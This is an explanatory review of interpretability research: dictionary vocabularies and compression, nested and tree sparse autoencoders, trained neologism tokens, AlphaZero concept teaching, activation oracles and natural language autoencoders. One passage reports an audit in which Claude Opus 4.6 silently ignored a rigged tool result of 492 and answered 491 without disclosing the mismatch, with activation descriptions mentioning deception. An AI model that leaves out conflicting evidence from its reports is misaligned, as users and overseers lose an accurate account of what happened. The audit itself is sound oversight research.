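The covering calculation works for any level of precision the translator chooses, but a faithful translation only has to be as precise as the model. Early-layer probes for Haiku's character count have an error of 5 characters. If that error reflects noise, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, separate labels for 42 and 43 would describe a difference that is barely present in the activation.

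It follows that the early layers don't need 150 labels, although this is an inference that the researchers don't draw themselves. Suppose 15 labels are spaced 10 characters apart. Rounding to the nearest one adds a typical error of 10/√12, or about 2.9 characters. If this is independent of the existing error, the total is

√(5² + 2.9²) ≈ 5.8 characters

A tenfold reduction in vocabulary therefore raises the typical error by less than one character.

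The right spacing probably varies along the line and between layers, and the layers that determine the line break may need finer labels. A better probe might also find information that the existing ones miss, and then 15 labels would be too few.

Written numbers can't be rounded nearly as freely. Štefánik and colleagues could usually recover a number's exact value from activations, so a vocabulary that merged 36 with 37 would lose a real distinction. The numbers from 0 to 999 still don't need a thousand labels, since ten labels for each of the three digit positions can name them all.

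Noise limits how many values of an attribute a model can distinguish, but it does much less to limit how many combinations of values the model can distinguish. If a model can reliably distinguish ten values of each of five attributes, it can also distinguish most of the 100,000 combinations. The translator still has to choose between naming the 50 values and naming the combinations.

### Counting bits instead of words

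One way to make that choice is to compare the total length of the descriptions. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. They prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for a given level of accuracy. Leaving aside the cost of sending the dictionary itself, the length is at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

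Here L is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Specifying one entry takes log₂ D bits.

They apply this to a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per strength, the length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers in the activation directly takes 5,376 bits.

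The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still gives the shortest description of the three, although it explains only 93% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

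Because of the logarithm, doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active entry. With 7 bits per strength again, the formula gives 584 bits for the smallest GPT-2 dictionary in the earlier table and 1,035 for the largest. The largest has 128 times as many entries, but its description of one activation is less than twice as long. A larger vocabulary therefore adds little work for someone who can look entries up, but much more for someone who has to learn or check them all.

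The researchers also trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits and compared those that were equally accurate. Dictionaries with many entries, few of them active at once, contained shapes close to whole digits, while those with few entries contained small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

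### When is a combined word worth having?

Description length gives a rule for when to add a combined entry. Suppose properties A and B each occur 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or it can have three entries that never occur together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The cost of an entry that is active with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

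If A and B are independent, they occur together 1% of the time. Separate entries for A and B then take 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits on average, and adding a combined entry raises this to 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If A and B occur together 5% of the time, adding the combined entry lowers the average to 3 × H(0.05) = 0.859 bits. The sparsity penalty would be lower with three entries in both cases.

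This rule helps with pairs, but it doesn't prevent the vocabulary from growing enormously when more attributes are combined. In the five-attribute example, the first formula gives 5 × (7 + log₂ 50), or about 63 bits, for the 50-word vocabulary and 7 + log₂ 100,000, or about 24 bits, for the 100,000-word vocabulary.

Even counting the bits needed to send the dictionary, the larger vocabulary eventually uses fewer bits in total. If an entry consists of 768 numbers of 7 bits each, the larger dictionary takes about 537 million more bits to send. It saves about 40 bits per description, so it makes up the difference after roughly 14 million descriptions, far fewer than the 300 million tokens used to train the GPT-2 dictionaries.

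A criterion for human readers would have to penalize each word more heavily. Ayonrinde and colleagues add one requirement for human readers, that they can understand each entry without knowing which others are active. The 100,000 combined words meet that requirement, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Naming the curve

A translator can describe a continuous quantity by naming its curve and giving a position on it, instead of listing pieces. "Character count: 42" takes one name and one number, which avoids the "complexity tax" that Gurnee and colleagues see in splitting the count among ten features. This approach simplifies the researchers' descriptions of computations even more, because rotating one curve against another replaces many separate interactions between features.

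This is difficult because someone has to know which quantity the curve represents. Gurnee and colleagues say that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes hard when a concept has no obvious scale. They didn't start with the curve. At first they didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only at newline tokens.

The researchers found the clues they needed in the dictionary, but even then they saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after testing them on text with known line widths. They therefore needed these fragmentary features to reach the simpler description.

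Software may be able to do part of this work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to describe a curve. A small group of entries can span the whole space that the curve lies in, so that the same entries are active at every point, or each entry can cover one stretch of the curve. Real dictionaries tend to do some of both, which the researchers call dilution. A single entry may then have no clear meaning, even though the group as a whole does.

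Their method groups entries by checking which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. Entries for neighboring stretches of a curve show these patterns even when their directions aren't similar. On artificial data made from known shapes, the method recovered the right groups and their shapes without labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found familiar curves and new ones. Bhalla and colleagues warn that it is unreliable when entries respond to several things at once. A person or another model still has to work out what a new curve measures.

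Another option is to build dictionaries from groups from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes dictionaries for image models in which each unit is a block of several directions, so one block could hold an entire circle. The descriptions took the fewest bits when blocks had two to four dimensions, and the best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. Most of the saving comes from specifying fewer units, because one block and its coordinates replace a list of separate entries.

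### Dictionaries with general and specific levels

A growing vocabulary is less of a problem if the old words keep their meanings. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't ensure this, because a general entry can split into more specific entries or lose some of its cases to them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents a dictionary that works at several sizes at once, with each smaller dictionary nested inside the next larger one.

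Their main dictionary has 65,536 entries. During training, the first 2,048 have to reconstruct each activation on their own, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = sum over the five sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries.

The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, and only the general "starts with S" entry is in the smallest dictionary. If that entry is active, the smallest dictionary reconstructs one of the two directions and has a squared error of 1. If a specific entry represents both directions instead, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither and its error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either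 case, so an ordinary loss wouldn't penalize absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active entries per token. The table compares their dictionary with an ordinary one of the same general type.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of absorption for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

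The nested version loses a little accuracy and takes about 50% longer to train. When the researchers increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, the nested version stayed stable or improved on almost all of their measures, while other designs often got worse.

One example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 entries, one entry responds to "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer responds to "Lily", which has its own entry. A nested dictionary of 25,000 entries also has an entry for "Lily", but its general entry still responds to the name.

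The vocabulary still grows under the nested design, but readers can stop at a sensible point. Someone who needs only broad categories can use the first 2,048 entries, and adding the rest doesn't make those labels wrong. However, the researchers chose the five sizes in advance, so they don't show how many levels of generality the model has.

### Making the tree explicit

A nested dictionary has general and specific entries but doesn't record which belong together. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each specific entry a parent and allows it to be active only when its parent is. During training, it also moves unused entries to parents whose cases the dictionary reconstructs badly.

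Activity alone is not enough to define a family. In one dictionary, an entry for time words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on political terms, so an entry for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like one of its subcategories.

Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's direction must help reconstruct the specific concept. They found that a much larger share of pairs met both conditions in their dictionary than in nested or ordinary ones.

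Most of their tests used dictionaries of about 24,000 entries for GPT-2 Small. The tree did about as well as the nested design on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations more accurately. In dictionaries ranging from 6,000 to 49,000 entries, its advantage on absorption and splitting was clearest at the smallest size and mostly disappeared at the largest. The tree also had many entries that were never active, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure.

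Trees can also shorten descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of animals and birds. An ordinary sparse dictionary would have separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", while a tree first specifies "animal" and then, only if that applies, whether it is a bird. If 20% of inputs involve animals and half of those are birds, the separate entries take 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits on average, and the tree takes H(0.20) + 0.20 × H(0.50) = 0.922. The tree's description is only 2% shorter, so the better reason to use a tree is that it keeps the general category readable.

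### Do the old entries survive?

Ordinary dictionaries may also keep more of their entries than earlier studies suggested. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model has a finite set of basic features and that each activation is a sum of at most K of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries than there are basic features needs at least 2K entries at a time for some activations.

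They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own. Describing that tree would take "sidewalktree" and another invented word, "nosidewalk", so keeping "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

The proof rules out the vocabulary of 100,000 combined words because it requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. A single entry for "blue square" fixes the proportion between the two properties, so it can't describe both an object that is strongly blue and only slightly square and an object that is the reverse. Varying strength worked against tiling in the same way in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues. Combined words are still worthwhile when properties are simply present or absent, or when their proportion hardly changes.

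According to the theory, a larger dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match at every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For directions from principal component analysis, the shared portion was usually zero and never above 15%.

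The researchers also looked at three hierarchies, including geography and species. General and specific categories were both easiest to find in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some general categories became harder to find at intermediate sizes, as feature splitting would predict, and then easier again at larger ones.

This conflicts with the finding by Chanin and colleagues that absorption is more common in larger dictionaries. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, not the activations that a language model uses to predict the next token. Another is that their theory applies only if the dictionary can use about as many entries at a time as the activation has features. A stricter limit again favors combined entries.

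## Can people and models learn new words for the missing categories?

People label the new entries in a larger dictionary with words they already know, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't expand their vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability needs neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words don't capture.

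They assume that people and models divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people and some only to models, and they expect even the seemingly shared ones to differ. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, AlphaGo won the game, and people still don't understand the general pattern behind the move. On this view, interpretability is a two-way communication problem, in which people need to refer to concepts that only models have and convey their own to models.

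The evidence is mixed on whether networks have categories that people lack words for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a program trained only on games it played against itself. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the match between chess networks and human concepts is fragile and weakens as the networks are optimized for performance. Existing words may therefore cover only part of what such a network represents.

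Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" fall between these extremes, though "doomscroll" is more precise. It is hard to tell in advance whether a word has the right level of detail, because the main sign is that people keep using it.

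New words could also keep researchers from assuming that a model's categories match their own. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a name that makes it easy to think the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind researchers that the neuron's category only overlaps with the human one.

### How to train a word

The method leaves the model itself unchanged and has three steps.

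1. Add a new token to the vocabulary. Its vector starts as a copy of the vector for an existing word, such as "Ensure".
2. Write requests that contain the new token, and pair each with one response that fits the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Freeze all of the model's weights and adjust only the new token's vector, so that the fitting responses become more likely.

Anyone who leaves the new word out of a prompt gets exactly the original model. The training minimizes

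loss = −ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

Here c is the change in the log probability of the fitting response since training began, and r is the same change for the other response. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2.

The first term rewards making the fitting response more likely relative to the other one. Used alone, it can improve while both responses become less likely, and when the researchers saw this happen, the model's text got worse. Suppose c is −5 and r is −15. The first term falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the fitting response is now about 150 times less likely. The second term rises from 0.69 to 1.31, so the total rises slightly, from 1.39 to 1.44, and minimizing the total does not favor this change.

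### A word for length and a word for variety

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried the method on a small model, Gemma 2B. Their length word replaces "Ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". They used 700 instructions and two length ranges, 400 to 600 and 600 to 1,000 words. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote an answer to each instruction, and they told it how many words to add or remove until the answer was in range. They used the final version as the fitting response and Gemini's first attempt as the other one.

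On new instructions, the original Gemma never met either limit, but many of its answers did with the new word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, the original model fell 344 words short of the minimum. With the new word, its recipe was within the range. The longer recipe was no better, because it lists ladyfingers as an ingredient but never uses them.

The new word makes the model keep more closely to the length range that the sentence gives in numerals, but doesn't itself stand for any particular length. It must do more than make answers longer, because the answers moved toward whichever range the prompt gave. But the researchers tested only the two ranges used in training, so it isn't clear that the word would work with, say, 250 to 300 words. They also didn't examine whether the model keeps a count of words as it writes.

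The second word stands for variety. Gemini answered each instruction several times, each time seeing its earlier answers and giving a different one. The researchers then trained the word so that a request for a third response, for example, favored Gemini's third answer over its second.

The researchers tested the new word by asking Gemma to pick a number from 1 to 9, treating one of the nine as the correct solution to a problem. Random guessing finds the right number within n attempts with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 40. The original Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so its chance is only about 20% even after 100 attempts. The new word made the guesses much more varied and raised this chance substantially. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy test, and variety among nine digits is a small part of what people mean by variety.

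In both cases, people already had the concept and the model had to learn it. A third word was for one of the model's own categories, the answers that Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they then asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", the answers averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not good" one. The researchers had to read the answers to find out what the word meant, and they noticed that Gemma gives low scores to refusals and to answers that dispute a question's premise, even when the dispute is justified.

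### Asking the model to define its word

A model might also be able to explain a new word directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B and then asked the model what they meant. The training included examples of each concept but no definitions. When asked about the word for wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt."

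The researchers checked these definitions by putting each one into the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A good definition should change the model's answers in about the same way as the word does. They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled from the model's answers to 12 questions. The table shows how far each one moved the answers from the model's normal behavior (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

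| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well, except the one for long answers. It raised the model's average length from 778 words to only about 1,040, which is 36% of the way to the training examples' average of 1,512. The word for short answers cut the average from 787 words to about 55.

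### "Give me a lack answer"

Some of the synonyms made no sense to people but still worked, and the researchers call these machine-only synonyms. They found the first, "lack", in an early experiment with a word for one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of that word, its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list.

The Greek origin is made up, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

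A model's definition of a word can work as an instruction even if it is false as an explanation. The plug-in test is useful for checking whether the definition has the same effect as the word on one chosen measure, but it can't establish that the two mean the same thing.

The training examples for the word for wrong answers were factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers to the question, but the compiled description tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The description scored 127%, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. The model also answered the 12 questions inconsistently, in some replies describing the word as producing a "friendly and helpful" tone.

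The synonyms may also reflect where a word's vector started more than what training changed. The vector for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The vector for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for an "accurate" answer, without any new word, produced 27% of the change toward short answers. Some of the synonyms' success could therefore have nothing to do with training, and comparing them with unrelated adjectives would show how much.

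The long description for "like" has a different problem. The researchers suspect that the frequency of "like" in the model's replies influenced Gemini, so the instruction to use the word may not have come from the model's description of it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

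### Do existing words work just as well?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for new words because describing every concept with existing ones would be too cumbersome, though they accept that it may be possible. If people had to replace "house" with a description every time, they would find it much harder to talk about houses or to form words like "houseboat".

The seven concepts in the follow-up can't show whether new words work for categories that English lacks. The researchers created the training examples with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," so each concept already had an adequate English description. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with such instructions on Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and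 the plain instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, the instruction was rated higher, at 6.9 out of 10 against 6.1 for the new word.

The model also seems to have learned their word for short answers as "brief" instead of as a numerical limit, since the training examples were meant to stay under 50 words but its answers often ran longer. When Park and colleagues used both words in one request, the average length rose to 82 words and the rating for children fell to 4.1, not far above the original model's 3.0. This weakens the argument that new words are valuable because they combine freely. Better training may help, since Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got much better results with pairs of words after training each word in a wider variety of sentences.

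A trained token can also work better than an existing word for the same concept. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new token on eight definitions of recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. The training included no examples of the technique in use. When a student's answer contained an error, Llama 3.1 8B recast it 62% of the time with the new token but only 17% of the time with the English word "recasting". With the English word, it mostly corrected the student openly. Including all eight definitions in the prompt raised the rate to 94%, but the model also "corrected" 90% of answers that had no errors, compared with 54% for the token.

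A single token seems better at pointing to something a model has already learned than at storing something new. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a long invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model answered basic questions about the Eiffel Tower correctly. It treated the Austral Tower as a famous landmark in Montevideo, but it made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article.

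Stronger models may not need a trained vector to learn a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also defined made-up words by putting ten examples in the prompt. Averaged over five concepts, the examples produced 46% of the intended change in Gemma and 96% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Similarly, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, found that the five models they compared over time could define only 13 to 30% of real Korean neologisms from the year their training data ended. The models could still infer a word's meaning from a single use.

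### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Unlike these experiments, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn a concept from a model. The participants were four current or former world chess champions.

The researchers first had to find concepts that the players might not know. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations, using as few of the network's numbers as possible, such that v · z⁺ was higher than v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and z⁻ the activation on a worse one. Such a direction may represent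 a goal of the preferred line.

Most of the directions were not useful, so the researchers applied two filters. To check that a concept could be taught, they used it to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

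Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
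|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses in those proportions imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the average gain would still be well above zero.

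Whether the players learned these particular concepts is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although such experienced players do that anyway. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, so some of the grandmasters' improvement could come from seeing how AlphaZero plays in general.

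One of the concepts shows why a label would be difficult to write. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The researchers describe the concept as strategically exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they say this may not fully capture it. One player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

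Go players may have picked up ideas from programs in a similar way. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence was highest just after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and has stayed above its earlier level, closer to that of the Go program Leela Zero. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before that match, and game records can't show what caused it.

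### What a new word costs its readers

A model can follow a word that people still don't understand. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for "likely" answers, those to which Gemini gives a higher average probability than a reference answer. With the word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. But a person can't see Gemini's probabilities, and the experiment didn't test whether people could learn to recognize likely answers. People using the word can therefore measure its effect but may not be able to predict it.

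Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful to the model, and they say that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness. A trained word is defined by the responses people want, so it needn't match any internal category the model already had. The AlphaZero concepts, by contrast, came from the network's activations.

Even a word that people can understand takes time to learn. The grandmasters saw about 12 puzzles per concept, counting repeats. At that rate, a vocabulary of 2,000 concepts would take about 24,000 puzzles. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes having language models teach people. This could make lessons easier to produce, but it wouldn't reduce the number of words to learn.

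This drawback is a reason to coin words only for concepts that come up often and are hard to describe. People already have a name for the character count and numerals for its values, so it doesn't need a new word. AlphaZero's bishop maneuver is a better candidate, but the concepts most in need of a new word may also be the hardest to learn. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

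## Can free text replace a fixed vocabulary?

People can usually describe what they want to mention in words they already have, so they don't coin a word for everything. A finite vocabulary is enough for this, since 100,000 tokens can form 10⁷⁵⁰ different texts of 150 tokens. Even the tiny share that make sense would be far too many for a dictionary to list. Sentences can also express how things relate. For example, "a blue square beside a red circle" shows which shape has which color, while the separate dictionary entries "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" don't.

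*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) contrasts free text with tools that can only combine items from a fixed list, such as tokens, dictionary entries or the classes of a probe. Unlike these tools, free text can express a concept that the list doesn't cover, provided that ordinary words can describe it. But a language model that writes about an activation can make things up, whereas a dictionary entry's strength comes from a simple calculation on the activation.

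### Asking questions about an activation

One kind of activation reader is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher inserts an activation where the vector for a word would normally go and asks, for example, what language the text is in. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests oracles trained on about a million examples. In most of these examples, the oracle had to identify words near the activation or recover the instructions the other model had received.

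About half of the answers in one test were vague or generic. In another test, the researchers asked the oracle to predict Qwen3 32B's answers to arithmetic problems just before the model gave them. It offered 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers caution that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's predictions, but they didn't check this rigorously.

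They also collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear whether or not a problem was missing information. The words were the same in both cases, but Qwen's state presumably differed. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases. It did get some information from activations, though. When the researchers pushed Qwen slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in Qwen's text.

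Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find for a model's internal states. The oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question instead of reading it from the activation. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, for example, the oracle can answer yes just because the question mentions it.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

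A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under study and needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

- **The describing model** receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It doesn't see the original text.
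- **The rebuilding model** is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, training minimizes

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The describing model writes several descriptions of each activation, and the rebuilding model reconstructs the activation from each description. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely, while ordinary regression trains the rebuilding model to reconstruct activations more accurately.

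The researchers rescale all activations to length 1, so the text only has to convey an activation's direction, not its size. If the guess is also rescaled, its squared distance from the activation is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. An error of 22 degrees gives a squared distance of 0.15. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean (an invented figure), the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A pair can therefore score well even when its guesses are off by a sizable angle.

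When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the describing model produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both models a warm start, using summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model would probably be considering at the end of each text snippet. They trained the describing model to write these summaries from the activations, and the rebuilding model to reconstruct the activations from the summaries.

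Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about the model's internal state. They were enough for an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows.

The text is less free than it seems, because a penalty during joint training keeps the describing model's writing close to what it learned in the warm start. Without the penalty, the two models could start using a new word for a category that has no name, and readers wouldn't understand it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The penalty keeps the text readable by discouraging new words, so the method has to describe unfamiliar categories in familiar ones.

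### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations against the text the model was reading. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real work on that subject that the passage doesn't name.

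The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the FVE kept rising. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Repetition is a more practical clue, because a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

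Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. If the two models were using a hidden code, these changes should have lowered it much more. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences did reduce it substantially, as expected when content is lost. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, including the meaning of false claims.

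### When the tool says 492

An arithmetic case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how free text compares with dictionary features. A user asked the model to solve a simple problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer rather than the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, like the one for 36 + 59. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When the model produced its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to the number it had calculated.

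So the two methods agree on what happened, although the dictionary features named here specify only the last two digits. "Ends with 91" also fits 391 and 591, so the model must represent the rest of the number in some other way, perhaps with features for rough size like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The free text gives the whole number, which is easier to read but doesn't show how the model represents it. The describing model may also have inferred the number from partial information.

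The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

### Do exact numbers survive?

One correct number doesn't show that translation into text generally preserves exact quantities. No published study seems to have tested this directly, for instance by having an NLA describe activations at known character counts. The closest evidence comes from researchers who used descriptions to look for unstated steps in math problems.

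Some of those descriptions were impressive. When Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. But the descriptions didn't reliably predict the models' answers. When the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions for Qwen2.5 7B contained almost no information about which number was used. Qwen is a small model that struggled with many of the problems, so this result may not apply to larger models.

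Free text has room for an exact number, since 42 takes only one or two tokens, but exactness barely lowers the loss. Suppose the character count is uniformly distributed from 1 to 150, is represented along a straight line, and accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation. The count's own variance is about 150²/12 = 1,875. Rounding it to the nearest ten adds an error with a variance of 10²/12, or about 8.3, which is 0.4% of the count's variance. Replacing "about 40" with "42" would raise the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by only about 0.00004. The gain would be larger if the counts lay along a winding curve, where neighboring counts are farther apart, but using the tokens for other content could still easily raise the FVE more.

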